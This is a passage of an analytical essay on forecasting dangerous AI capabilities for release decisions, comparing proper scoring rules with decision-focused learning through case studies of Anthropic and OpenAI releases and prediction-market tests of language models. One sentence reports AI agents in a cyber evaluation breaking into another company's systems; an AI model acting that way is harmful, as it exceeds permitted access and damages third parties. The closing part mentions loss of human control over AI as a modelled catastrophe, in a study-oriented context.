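Success on common events wouldn't show that the systems can tell a 1% risk from a 3% risk. Suppose an event has a true chance of 1% and a forecaster always says 3%. If forecasts above 2% trigger a pause, this error would cause a pause that an accurate forecast wouldn't, but it would worsen the expected Brier score by only 0.0004. The gap between two of the language models in Abaluck's comparison was about 0.015, nearly forty times as large. Validating the systems by their average Brier score could therefore miss the errors that affect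 whether a release is paused. An evaluation that gave more weight to low cut-offs would help, but it would still need a very large number of rare events.

Abaluck leaves the exact trigger level to a separate analysis. A 10% chance of human extinction within a year would require immediate action, but even a modest chance could justify a shutdown. To combine several risks into one figure, Abaluck suggests that the rule might use the largest of them. Three independent disasters with a 4% chance each would then produce a headline figure of 4%, below a 5% trigger, even though the chance of at least one is about 11.5%.

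Abaluck also concedes that a regulator would ideally have forecasts of how much a particular remedy would reduce the risk, whereas the systems would estimate the risk if development continues. Pausing one company might help very little if a rival were about to release an equally dangerous model. Abaluck expects forecasts of each remedy's effect to depend heavily on the remedy's details. A regulator could learn from the simpler forecasts that some action is needed, but not which action.

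Written risk assessments have an advantage here because they can explain where the risk comes from and which safeguard would reduce it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a related point about AI in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk through their choices. This is a good objection to using one probability for every situation, but it is weaker against making a separate forecast for each action the developer could take.

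### Claude Opus 4

Four recent cases test whether thresholds change what developers do. The first began with a forecast in words. In early 2025, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which guard against misuse for weapons and theft of the model, but it prepared them anyway. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it believed that near-future models faced "an increasing risk of meeting this threshold".

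That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections in place. The company hadn't determined whether the model needed them, and its announcement gave no probability that it did. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* relays some of the evidence, citing Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, who had told *TIME* that in internal tests the model was better than its predecessors at advising novices on producing biological weapons.

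Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic released Opus 4 with filters against a narrow class of weapons-related requests and with stronger security. It reserved the right to remove these protections if further tests showed that the model fell short of the threshold.

Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have released Opus 4 without the protections if its policy had allowed it. The policy then in force required them because the company hadn't determined that the model was far enough below the threshold. But Anthropic described launching with them as a proactive decision, made partly so that it could test and refine the protections before it needed them. The threshold at least gave the company something to prepare for.

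### Claude Mythos 5 and novel weapons

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with extra safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with relevant safeguards lifted. Anthropic had to judge whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

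Anthropic's system card describes the overall risk of catastrophe from new weapons in words, as "low, but higher than for any previous model, and with significant uncertainty". Anthropic also judges that the model could materially improve a well-resourced team's chances of developing a weapon and might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

Anthropic acted on these concerns even though it had concluded that the model was below the threshold. It says it deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. If the model lacked the dangerous capability, this was a false alarm in the sense used here, and it blocked legitimate questions from biologists.

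The threshold doesn't appear to have been binding. If a model crosses it, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and do some policy work. It had already done much of this for Fable 5. A different verdict might have changed the details or the company's explanation, but probably not the main safeguard.

This may also affect how much work goes into a forecast. The system card says that when the necessary safeguards are already in place, Anthropic may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the answer is "less load-bearing" for its overall assessment. Supporters of decision-focused learning would approve, since a more accurate forecast wouldn't change the action. But someone with a different cut-off, or a researcher building a record of past forecasts, would lose useful information.

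AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 days after the launch, which changed the terms of access again. Anthropic again found that its later model, Mythos 5.1, fell short of the threshold, "with some uncertainty", and gave the general version, Fable 5.1, the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

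### Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the best evidence that a threshold can change what a developer does. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had rated its previous models one level lower, at High. OpenAI based the new judgment on tests from the preceding few days and on expert assessments, and gave no probability.

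OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements, while other work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that, after more testing, the company now believed that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the new safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to the public but initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers.

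The threshold delayed parts of Astra's development and release and changed the terms of access, but it didn't prevent the release. OpenAI designed its framework to work this way.

The Critical threshold doesn't account for all of the delay. OpenAI had separately paused certain training for two weeks after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but the pause covered some of its training. OpenAI kept some larger training runs on hold for longer while it set stricter requirements, and restarted one of them on 28 August.

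It is hard to know how OpenAI would have treated Astra without the threshold, since the Hugging Face incident had already led it to tighten its controls. But OpenAI tightened them further when it decided that Astra might be Critical, and its framework required safeguards even for internal use. The threshold was probably responsible for at least some of the added controls.

### Anthropic's delay in November 2026

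In the most recent case, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Ortutay, no specific incident prompted the delay. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, which means making a model act in line with human values and intentions.

Amodei also described a separate pause in the general release of new frontier models. He explained that the filters for detecting misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Johnson reports that the six-week delay applies to the release. Ortutay and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, report that it applies to training, although Nolan's headline refers to the release.

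Both decisions imply forecasts. Anthropic expected more capable models to need better filters, and it expected its next model to need better security and alignment than it could provide in November. The news accounts mention no probability for either forecast and no capability threshold that a model had crossed. Weak safeguards appear to have caused the release pause, so a more accurate capability forecast might not have changed it.

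Anthropic can extend the training delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. That leaves the decision to the company's judgment, as one would expect under a policy based on argument. Although Anthropic has struggled to define a capability threshold, its chief executive, Amodei, wants legislation that could block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

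Another of Amodei's proposals depends less on forecasting. Nolan reports that Amodei wants a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer can use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Applying the waiting period still requires judging whether a model is significantly more powerful, but not estimating the chance that it is dangerous.

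### Turning these judgments into scores

For each of these decisions, the table gives a question the developer could have answered with a probability and the information needed to score the answer.

| Case | A question to forecast | What a scorer would need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Does the model meet the ASL-3 capability threshold as worded in May 2025? | A later finding about Opus 4 itself, using the same wording |
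| Claude Mythos 5 | Could a well-resourced team use the model in place of a world-leading weapons specialist? | The result of an agreed substitute for a test that would be too dangerous to run |
| Astra | Will further testing by 1 September show that the model meets the Critical threshold? | OpenAI's finding, preferably checked by outside testers |
| Anthropic's next model | If training starts in November, will the model need stronger safeguards than Anthropic has ready? | What the model could have done, how well the existing safeguards would have worked, and what standard they had to meet |

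A year after the Opus 4 release, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether Mythos 5, a much more capable model, met the threshold for helping people make known weapons. Anthropic treated the model as though it did and applied the protections. A scorer can't use that decision as the outcome of a forecast, because Anthropic applies the protections to models that may not need them.

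The wording of the question also matters. On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published its finding on Mythos 5, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat more closely. A forecast made in early May would have been about a different threshold, and a scorer would need to know which version the forecaster had in mind.

The Astra question is the easiest to score. Suppose that on 7 August OpenAI had given Astra a 25% chance of being found to meet the threshold by 1 September. The finding was positive, so the forecast's Brier score would have been 0.56. A forecast of 2% would have scored 0.96, and one of 80% would have scored 0.04. But OpenAI would have made both the forecast and the finding, so the score would partly have measured how consistent its own judgments were.

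Calculating decision loss would also require a record of the options available. In all four cases, the developer had options besides releasing the model without extra safeguards and holding it back entirely. Suppose that a restricted release carries a loss of 0.2 if the model is harmless and 2 if it is dangerous, because the safeguards sometimes fail. The loss is still 1 for holding back a harmless model and 19 for releasing a dangerous one without restrictions. The developer should then release the model without restrictions if the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1.2%, restrict it if the chance is between about 1.2% and 29%, and hold it back if the chance is higher.

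With these costs, forecasts of 2% and 25% lead to the same restricted release. This supports the view that a developer can make a sensible decision without a precise number. Restriction is reasonable across a wide range of probabilities, so "we cannot rule it out" may be enough reason to choose it.

The same phrase is much less useful to other people. A customer or regulator whose own cut-off is 10% would want to know whether the developer meant 2% or 25%. Researchers can't check the phrase for calibration either, since it could mean either. A developer could add a probability to its written argument, with the exact wording of the threshold and a date for judging the outcome, without letting the probability settle the release. But if a regulator used the published number to trigger a pause, as Abaluck proposes, the developer would have a reason to report a lower one.

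## Whether the forecasting model is wrong enough, and the data plentiful enough

A developer that wants to put a probability in its written argument can fit a forecasting procedure to its past models. Whether to train the procedure on a proper score or on decision loss depends partly on how far its possible forecasts are from the truth and how many outcomes the developer can learn from.

### Why fitting first wins when the model is right

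Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compared three ways of learning from n past cases:

- Fit a forecasting model by maximum likelihood, then take the action that is best if the model is right. Maximum likelihood chooses the forecasts that make the observed outcomes most probable, which is the same as minimising the average logarithmic score. This is predict-then-optimise, trained on a strictly proper score.
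- Choose the forecasting model whose recommended actions would have cost least in the past cases. This is decision-focused learning.
- Skip the forecasting model and choose the single action that would have cost least on average.

Each method was judged by its regret, the extra expected loss from the chosen action compared with the best one. Regret depends on which past cases are sampled, so each method has a distribution of regrets.

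If the family of forecasting models contains the truth, all three regrets shrink towards zero at a rate of about 1/n. The theorem is that, with enough data, fitting first is no more likely than decision training to exceed any given amount of regret, and decision training is no more likely than the third method to exceed it.

If the forecasting model is misspecified, the order reverses. As data accumulate, the third method's regret still goes to zero, while the regret of the other two levels off above zero, with decision training's no higher than that of fitting first. The third method doesn't suit release decisions, though, because the right action depends on each AI model's test results. A rule that can treat every past AI model differently will fit the record perfectly but be useless for the next one.

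The theorem assumes that the cases are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, that the decision maker knows the cost function, and that one setting of the forecasting model's parameters is best. It also assumes that the best action changes smoothly as those parameters change. A developer that can only release an AI model or hold it back doesn't meet the last condition, because its best action switches abruptly at a cut-off.

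The proof rests on the fact that expected cost is flat at its lowest point. For a model with one parameter, whose true value is θ₀ and whose estimate is θ̂, the regret is therefore approximately

½ h (θ̂ − θ₀)²,

where h measures how sharply the cost curves upwards. Since h is the same for both kinds of training, the method with the less variable estimate has the lower regret. A classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, limits how precise an estimate can be for a given amount of data, and maximum likelihood reaches that limit in large samples.

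Decision training usually falls short of the limit because, as Liu explains, converting predictions into actions and actions into losses discards much of the information in the data.

Suppose the highest-scoring harmless model in a developer's record scored 60 on a biology test and the lowest-scoring dangerous one scored 80. Any dividing line between 60 and 80 would have caused no losses, so decision training can't determine where in that range to put it. Fitting a curve of known steepness can, because it also uses all the other scores.

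Without test scores, the two kinds of training would lead to the same release decision. If holding back a safe model counts as a loss of 1 and releasing a dangerous one as a loss of 19, then holding back every past model would have produced a smaller total loss than releasing them all exactly when more than 5% of them were dangerous. The methods differ only when the developer uses what it learned from some models to forecast whether others are dangerous.

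Elmachtoub and colleagues tested the theorem on a shop that orders five products before it knows the demand. Each unsold unit costs 1 and each unit short costs 5. The correct model used the true variation in demand, while the wrong model exaggerated it for most products. For the first product, average demand was 3 with a standard deviation of 1, but the wrong model set the standard deviation at 5. Someone who fits this model before choosing an order will estimate average demand correctly but order about 7.8 units, when the best order is 4.0. Decision training can improve the order by underestimating average demand, though this makes the forecast less accurate.

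With samples of 10 to 50, fitting first had the lowest regret of the three methods when the model was right and the highest when it was wrong. A portfolio problem gave the same result. As the researchers made the model more wrong in steps, the methods' ranking gradually reversed.

### How wrong is wrong enough

Under the 2023 theorem, the winning method changes as soon as the model is even slightly wrong. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, raises this problem. Every real model is at least slightly wrong, so the theorem read literally would always favour decision training.

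The follow-up splits regret into three parts. The first remains even with unlimited data, and it is never larger under decision training than under fitting first. Decision training avoids the second, a random fluctuation that shrinks as 1/√n with n data points. The third shrinks as 1/n, and fitting first does better on it if the model is nearly right. Decision training therefore makes large regrets rarer when the model is wrong enough, but fitting first can do so when the model is close to the truth.

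Which method does better can depend on the number of past cases, n, even if the model is equally wrong at every n. Suppose, for illustration, that average regret is 0.10 + 2/n for fitting first and 0.05 + 4/n for decision training. With 20 cases, fitting first has lower regret, at 0.20 against 0.25. The two are equal at 40 cases, and at 200 decision training has lower regret, at 0.07 against 0.11.

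*The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (Lan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison precise by measuring the model's error against sampling noise, which shrinks as 1/√n. Fitting first has lower regret when the error is much smaller than the noise, and decision training has lower regret when the error is much larger. When the two are about equal, neither method is always better, because fitting first varies less from sample to sample and decision training has less systematic error.

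In the running example, forecaster A gave a 4% chance to models whose true chance was 10%, an error of six percentage points. With 20 known outcomes and a true rate of 10%, chance alone typically puts the observed rate off by about seven points, so an error like A's is no larger than the noise. With 1,000 outcomes, the noise is about one point, and A's error is about six times that. Decision training may therefore not be justified on a short record, even for a flawed model that would justify it on a long one.

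Lan and colleagues also find that if a small change in the model's own parameters could reproduce an error, the error's effect on the decision is negligible compared with the noise. A developer therefore can't judge the case for decision training just from how badly its forecasts fit.

### Faster learning when the action jumps

These results assume that actions change smoothly. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) studies problems in which the best action changes abruptly, such as yes-or-no classification. A release decision with costs of 1 and 19 also fits its framework.

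In the simplest example, each case has a feature x between −1 and 1, and the average cost of acting equals x, so the decision maker should act when x is below zero. She knows that the cost rises one for one with x, but she has to learn from noisy data where the cost crosses zero. The fit-first method estimates the crossing point from the averages of all the data. Decision training tries every possible crossing point and keeps the one that would have led to the lowest cost on those data.

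Placing the crossing point a distance θ from the truth adds θ²/2 to the average loss. Small errors therefore add very little, for the same reason that wrong decisions in close calls do. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 cases, regret fell at about 1/n with fitting first and about n^(−2/3) with decision training. At those rates, reducing regret tenfold takes ten times as much data with fitting first and about 32 times as much with decision training.

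The general result depends on how common near-ties are. Suppose the share of cases in which the best action beats the next best by less than δ shrinks in proportion to δ^α. If the model is right, and some technical conditions hold, regret falls at least as fast as these rates, apart from logarithmic factors:

- n^(−(1+α)/2) for fitting first;
- n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)) for decision training.

In the simple example α is 1, which gives the two rates seen in the simulations. If α is 0, meaning near-ties are unlimited, both rates are 1/√n and fitting first loses its advantage. Hu and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only what the model implies about actions can beat the second rate in general. Fitting first does better because it also uses what the model implies about the size of the costs.

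All of this requires the right model. Hu and colleagues note that when the model is wrong, decision training still approaches the best decision rule the family of models allows, while fitting first may not.

They tested both cases on a shortest-path problem with 40 road segments and 50 to 1,000 training examples. Direct decision training was too slow to run, so they used SPO+, the surrogate loss described earlier. Fitting the model first led to better decisions when the model was correct. SPO+ led to better decisions when the model was linear and too simple, though those decisions could still be poor.

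They also tried a third model, flexible enough to approximate almost any relationship. With this model, fitting first did nearly as well as with the correct one and beat SPO+. A developer that knows its model is wrong can therefore try a more flexible model before it changes the loss. But flexibility doesn't always solve the problem, as Elmachtoub and Grigas's results with random forests showed.

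Flexible models also need more data. Elmachtoub and colleagues end their 2023 paper by cautioning that a correct model may have too many parameters to estimate accurately from a finite sample. A small, wrong model may then lead to better decisions. Developers with few past outcomes are likely to be in this position, which limits how much they can gain from a flexible model.

### When conditions keep changing

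The theorems above also assume that past cases are a guide to the next one, but AI models, tests and thresholds change from one generation to the next. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) allows both the data and the costs to change over time.

In each round, the decision maker sees the features of a new case, predicts the costs and acts. She then learns the true costs and updates her forecasting model. Capitaine and colleagues smooth the choice of action so that training has a usable gradient, and give two methods for updating the model. They prove that one method's average regret per round, measured against the best single setting of the model in hindsight, shrinks towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The guarantee for the other method uses a harder comparison, in which the best setting can change every round.

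Both guarantees require near-ties to be uncommon, but neither requires the forecasting model to be right. In a simulated problem of choosing items under a weight limit, the methods beat online versions of accuracy training and SPO+, whether or not conditions changed.

This work answers the objection that decision training only suits a stable world. But it still needs plenty of data, because its guarantees improve with the number of rounds and are weak after only 20 releases. It also assumes that the decision maker learns the true losses after every round, which a developer often won't.

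### Which case capability forecasts resemble

Capability forecasts almost certainly come from misspecified models. The usual method extends a simple curve through past results, and those results depend on how hard the testers tried. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple agent program. The best public agent using the same model scored 62.2%.

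Pimpale and colleagues compared six ways of forecasting leading models' benchmark scores. Two predict a score directly from either a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predict a general measure of ability and then convert it into a benchmark score. That measure is either the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, or PC-1, a single number that summarises the model's results across several benchmarks.

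To test these methods, they divided 38 language models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earliest group and forecast the second, then added the second group and forecast the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points across six benchmarks.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
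| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

These errors cover only models that were the best at the time of their release, so they rest on few data points. For their own forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings, because Elo ratings were available for almost all leading models. They forecast that by January 2026 the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple agent and 87% with the best available agent.

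In November 2025, Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, about six points below the higher forecast. The same model scored about 74% with the minimal agent used on one of the benchmark's own leaderboards, roughly 20 points above the lower forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used a different agent, so that gap is only approximate. They had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they didn't account for gains from letting models reason for longer.

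The forecasts for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, were 55% and 66%. Anthropic reported 76.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in autumn 2025, but it allowed ten attempts at each challenge, so the score is hard to compare with the forecasts.

Experts made a larger error about biology. In a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, most biosecurity experts and superforecasters expected AI would not match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. A developer that scheduled its safeguards by this forecast would have introduced them about five years late.

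How much these errors matter depends on where the threshold is. Suppose a developer's policy had required new safeguards once a model passed 70% on SWE-bench Verified. The forecast of 87% would have led to the right preparations despite its error, while the forecast of 54% would have left the developer unprepared. With a threshold of 85%, the higher forecast would have caused a false alarm. Supporters of decision-focused learning can fairly say that average error doesn't capture these differences.

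But these are forecasts of test scores, which are much easier to check than dangerous capabilities. To train on decision loss, a developer needs to know which past models were dangerous. The shop in the experiments could learn from 10 to 50 samples because each one showed exactly how much customers wanted. A record of 10 to 50 model releases might contain one dangerous model or none.

### Twenty release decisions

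Suppose a developer makes 20 release decisions, and each model independently has a 5% chance of having crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. The chance that none has crossed it is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

The table compares two crude policies, releasing every model and holding every model back. At the usual losses of 1 and 19, both have an expected loss of 19.

| Dangerous models among the 20 | Chance | Loss from releasing all | Loss from holding all back |
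| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36% | 0 | 20 |
| One | 38% | 19 | 19 |
| Two or more | 26% | 38 or more | 18 or less |

So 36% of the time, the record makes reckless releasing look perfect, and another 38% of the time, it makes the two policies look equally good. Decision loss can hardly rank forecasters on such a record, because their scores depend almost entirely on whether one or two rare events happened. The developer would need 59 decisions just to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous model. At four decisions a year, that would take almost 15 years.

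Proper scores have this problem too. If none of the 20 models is dangerous, a forecaster who always says 0% gets perfect Brier and logarithmic scores.

With a longer record, decision loss can even be the quicker test. Suppose the models are still the 2% and 10% ones, and one forecaster reports their true chances while another says 6% for every model. By a rough calculation, the average gap between the forecasters' scores reaches twice its standard error after about 180 outcomes under decision loss, 450 under the logarithmic score and 550 under the Brier score. Decision loss is quickest because the two forecasters disagree about releasing half the models. But it cannot separate forecasters whose reports always lead to the same action, however long the record.

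Real records would probably be less informative than these calculations suggest, because successive models resemble one another. Once a model has a capability, its successors usually will too. Twenty models might then provide evidence about a single crossing, and a forecaster would mainly have to predict when it happens.

Forecasters of ordinary events have far more data to learn from. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) scored AI agents on 287 resolved questions about subjects such as the economy, health and sport. The best agent's squared error was about 31% lower than that of a forecaster who always said 50%. Five of the eight agents that could search for information scored within about a point of one another on a 100-point scale, so even hundreds of questions may not clearly rank the best agents.

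A developer could use the same approach for capabilities by asking its forecasters many questions that resolve quickly, such as the next model's score on each of 50 tests. A proper score can use every answer, but decision loss at the release cut-off can't use them directly because most don't determine a release. Scoring these forecasts would identify badly calibrated forecasters long before 59 releases had gone by, though success at predicting test scores wouldn't establish that someone can forecast danger.

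For now, the small number of outcomes favors training on a proper score more strongly than misspecification favors training on decision loss. The case for a proper score would weaken if developers pooled their records or found a large error near the cut-off that more data didn't remove.

### No direct test so far

No published study appears to train dangerous-capability forecasts on decision loss or score them by it. The case for doing so, and much of the case against, rests on results from routing, stock control and similar problems.

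Researchers could run a partial test with data like those of Pimpale and colleagues, treating a certain score on a hacking benchmark as a stand-in for a dangerous capability and forecasting which models will reach it. They would train one version of the forecasting model on the logarithmic score and another on decision loss, using only data from older models, and then count each version's misses and false alarms on newer ones. Repeating this with different relative weights on misses and false alarms, and with different numbers of older models, would show how much data the decision-loss version needs to outperform the other.

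## How unequal costs separate a release from a financial bet

Researchers who compare training methods can try several weights for misses and false alarms. A developer about to release a model has to choose one, and people disagree widely about what it should be. Investors hardly face this problem, because they measure every error in money, mostly their own.

Two other features of finance make it easy to score forecasts by the decisions they lead to. An investor can hold hundreds of positions and adjust the size of each one slightly as her forecasts change. Market prices then show how each decision turned out, often within a day, including decisions not to buy. She may have thousands of scored decisions in a year, while a developer that releases four models has at most four.

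### A bet on which the two scores agree

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A price of 50 cents implies a chance of about 50%. Suppose a bettor thinks the chance is 60% and wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible over a long series of such bets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) shows that her best plan is to put 60% of her wealth on the event and 40% against it, a strategy known as Kelly betting.

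If the event happens, her wealth grows by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. If it doesn't, she keeps 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 of her wealth. The two opposite bets partly cancel out, so her net stake is 20% of her wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) calculates the same stake with the formula (p − price)/(1 − price), which here is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

Growth compounds, so it is natural to measure it in logarithms. The logarithm of 1.2 is log 0.6 − log 0.5, which is her logarithmic score minus the market's when the event happens. The logarithm of 0.8 is the same difference when the event doesn't happen. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, states this as a general fact about Kelly betting, so for this bettor the decision score and the logarithmic score are the same number.

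Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, write the expected growth as

D(truth, market) − D(truth, bettor),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The bettor's wealth grows if she is closer to the truth than the market is. If the true chance is 60%, it grows by about 2% per bet, or roughly 7.5-fold over 100 bets. If the true chance is 55%, she gains almost nothing, because her 60% is about as far off as the market's 50%. If she says 80% when the truth is 55%, she loses about 14% per bet, even though she is betting on the right side.

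The scores agree because every change in her forecast changes her stake. A developer that can only release a model or hold it back takes the same action whether the forecast is 6% or 60%. A bettor who always buys one contract is in a similar position, because her choice depends only on whether her forecast is above or below the price. Yang and colleagues give an example with a true chance of 60% and a price of 50 cents. The table adds the result of Kelly betting to their example.

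| | Forecaster who says 45% | Forecaster who says 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected Brier score | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Expected profit from one contract | −10 cents | +10 cents |
| Typical change in wealth per Kelly bet | −2.5% | −25% |

With fixed stakes, the exaggerated forecast wins because it is on the right side of the price. With Kelly stakes it loses badly.

### Choosing a portfolio

Investors who choose a portfolio also adjust their stakes, but they must forecast many returns at once. The standard method, which goes back to Harry Markowitz, trades off expected return against risk. *Decision-Focused Learning for Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimization via KKT-Based Reformulation* (2026) points out that small forecasting errors can greatly change the resulting portfolio.

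Suppose two shares each have a true expected return of 5%, a volatility of 20% and a correlation of 0.9 with each other. The best portfolio is half of each. For an investor with a typical dislike of risk (a coefficient of 3 in the standard formula), the fraction to put in the first share is

½ + (forecast for the first − forecast for the second) / 0.024.

If she forecasts 6% and 5%, she puts 92% of her money in the first share, which lowers her risk-adjusted return by about 0.2 percentage points a year. If she forecasts 6% for both, her squared error is twice as large, but she still splits her money equally between them and loses no return. *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection* (2024) starts from this mismatch between squared error and portfolio quality.

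When a model is trained on the decision alone, the training signal can be noisy or vanish, because small changes in the holdings barely affect the result near the best portfolio. *Decision-focused Sparse Tangent Portfolio Optimization* (2026) therefore trains its forecasting model on a weighted mix of the shortfall from the best portfolio and the squared error, much like the combined loss for wind farms. The model predicts the next period's returns from a window of past returns.

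Decision training doesn't guarantee better portfolios. In a portfolio test by Mandi and colleagues, SPO+ did only slightly better than training for accuracy, and some other methods did worse. If the gains are that small where data is plentiful and losses are measured in money, an AI developer has little reason to expect large gains in release decisions.

### Language models ranked by accuracy and by profit

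Prediction markets let researchers score the same forecasts both ways. Yang and colleagues collected forecasts by 23 language models, counting variants, on 1,367 events that ended before 11 October 2025. They calculated each model's Brier score and the average payout from betting $1 on whichever side of each contract was priced below the model's forecast probability. The ranks below are out of 24 because they include the market's own prices as a forecaster.

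| Model | Brier score | Rank | Payout per $1 | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 0.184 | 1 | $0.94 | 6 |
| o3 | 0.188 | 5 | $0.96 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 10 | $0.98 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | 16 | $0.97 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 20 | $0.81 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 24 | $0.88 | 14 |

Every model lost money. Across all 24 forecasters, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.17. Some of the disagreement is surely noise, since the margin of error on Claude Opus 4.1's payout is 9 cents either way, enough to move the model most of the way down the table.

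More recent models do better, and the size of the bets turns out to matter a great deal. Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, show how to turn any strictly proper score into a betting plan. For the Brier score, the plan is to buy contracts in proportion to the gap between the forecast p and the price q. Buying 2(p − q) contracts gives a profit of

2(p − q)(y − q) = [(y − q)² − (y − p)²] + (p − q)²,

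where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The bracket is the forecaster's Brier advantage over the market. The last term is never negative, so a forecaster who beats the market on the Brier score makes a profit, before trading costs. One who does slightly worse than the market can also profit if she disagrees with it strongly enough.

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works for the prediction market Kalshi, tested this on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models. In simulated trades that ignored the effect of the bets on prices, the plan returned 39% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 29% for Claude Fable 5 and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which had better Brier scores than the market. One version of GPT-5.5 had a slightly worse score than the market but still returned 17%. Full Kelly betting lost essentially the whole stake for four of the five models shown in detail, because it bets too much on overconfident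 forecasts. A bettor who isn't sure of her probabilities should therefore stake less than the Kelly formula prescribes.

Gu and colleagues also constructed four artificial forecasters with the same Brier advantage over the market but different patterns of disagreement with it. Their returns ranged from 38% to 49%. When all four were equally far behind the market, their losses ranged from 30% to 77%. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecaster fixed and changed only how an agent chose and sized its bets. The results changed materially, though the sample was modest. Trading return therefore depends on the betting plan as well as the forecaster.

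A bettor's profit also depends on the market's rules. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that accuracy and profit ranked forecasters of the 2024 US presidential election in the same order, both nationally and in the battleground states. But fees and betting limits on one exchange, PredictIt, held some prices below $1, so a trader could profit from those rules without forecasting any better. Bookmakers' margins affect profit in football betting too. Grady and colleagues had language models bet through a simulated Premier League season at odds that included a bookmaker's margin of about 5%. Every model lost money on average, and the best lost 8%.

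Even in finance, a decision score can fail to separate the quality of a forecast from the rules for acting on it. Deciding whether to release an AI model raises additional problems that a trader doesn't face.

### Losses that nobody can average out

The Kelly bettor above loses a fifth of her wealth on a bad day and bets again the next. Her plan works because good and bad outcomes average out over many bets. A developer can't rely on this if missing one dangerous capability could cause a catastrophe, because good outcomes from other releases wouldn't reverse the harm.

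Waiting is also more attractive when a developer can correct a false alarm by releasing the model later but can't undo a miss. Suppose one more month of testing would settle whether a model is dangerous, and that delaying a harmless model by a month is a loss of 0.1, compared with 1 for never releasing it and 19 for a miss. Waiting is then better than releasing immediately whenever the chance of danger is above 0.1/19.1, or about 0.5%. The cut-off for holding the model back permanently is about ten times as high.

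Some economists avoid putting catastrophe and ordinary losses in the same units. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and making it safer. The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. In one scenario, Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe, based on the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. A policy of doing more safety research first lowers that probability to 8% and reduces the value customers get from five years of service by 13%. Gan reports the two results separately.

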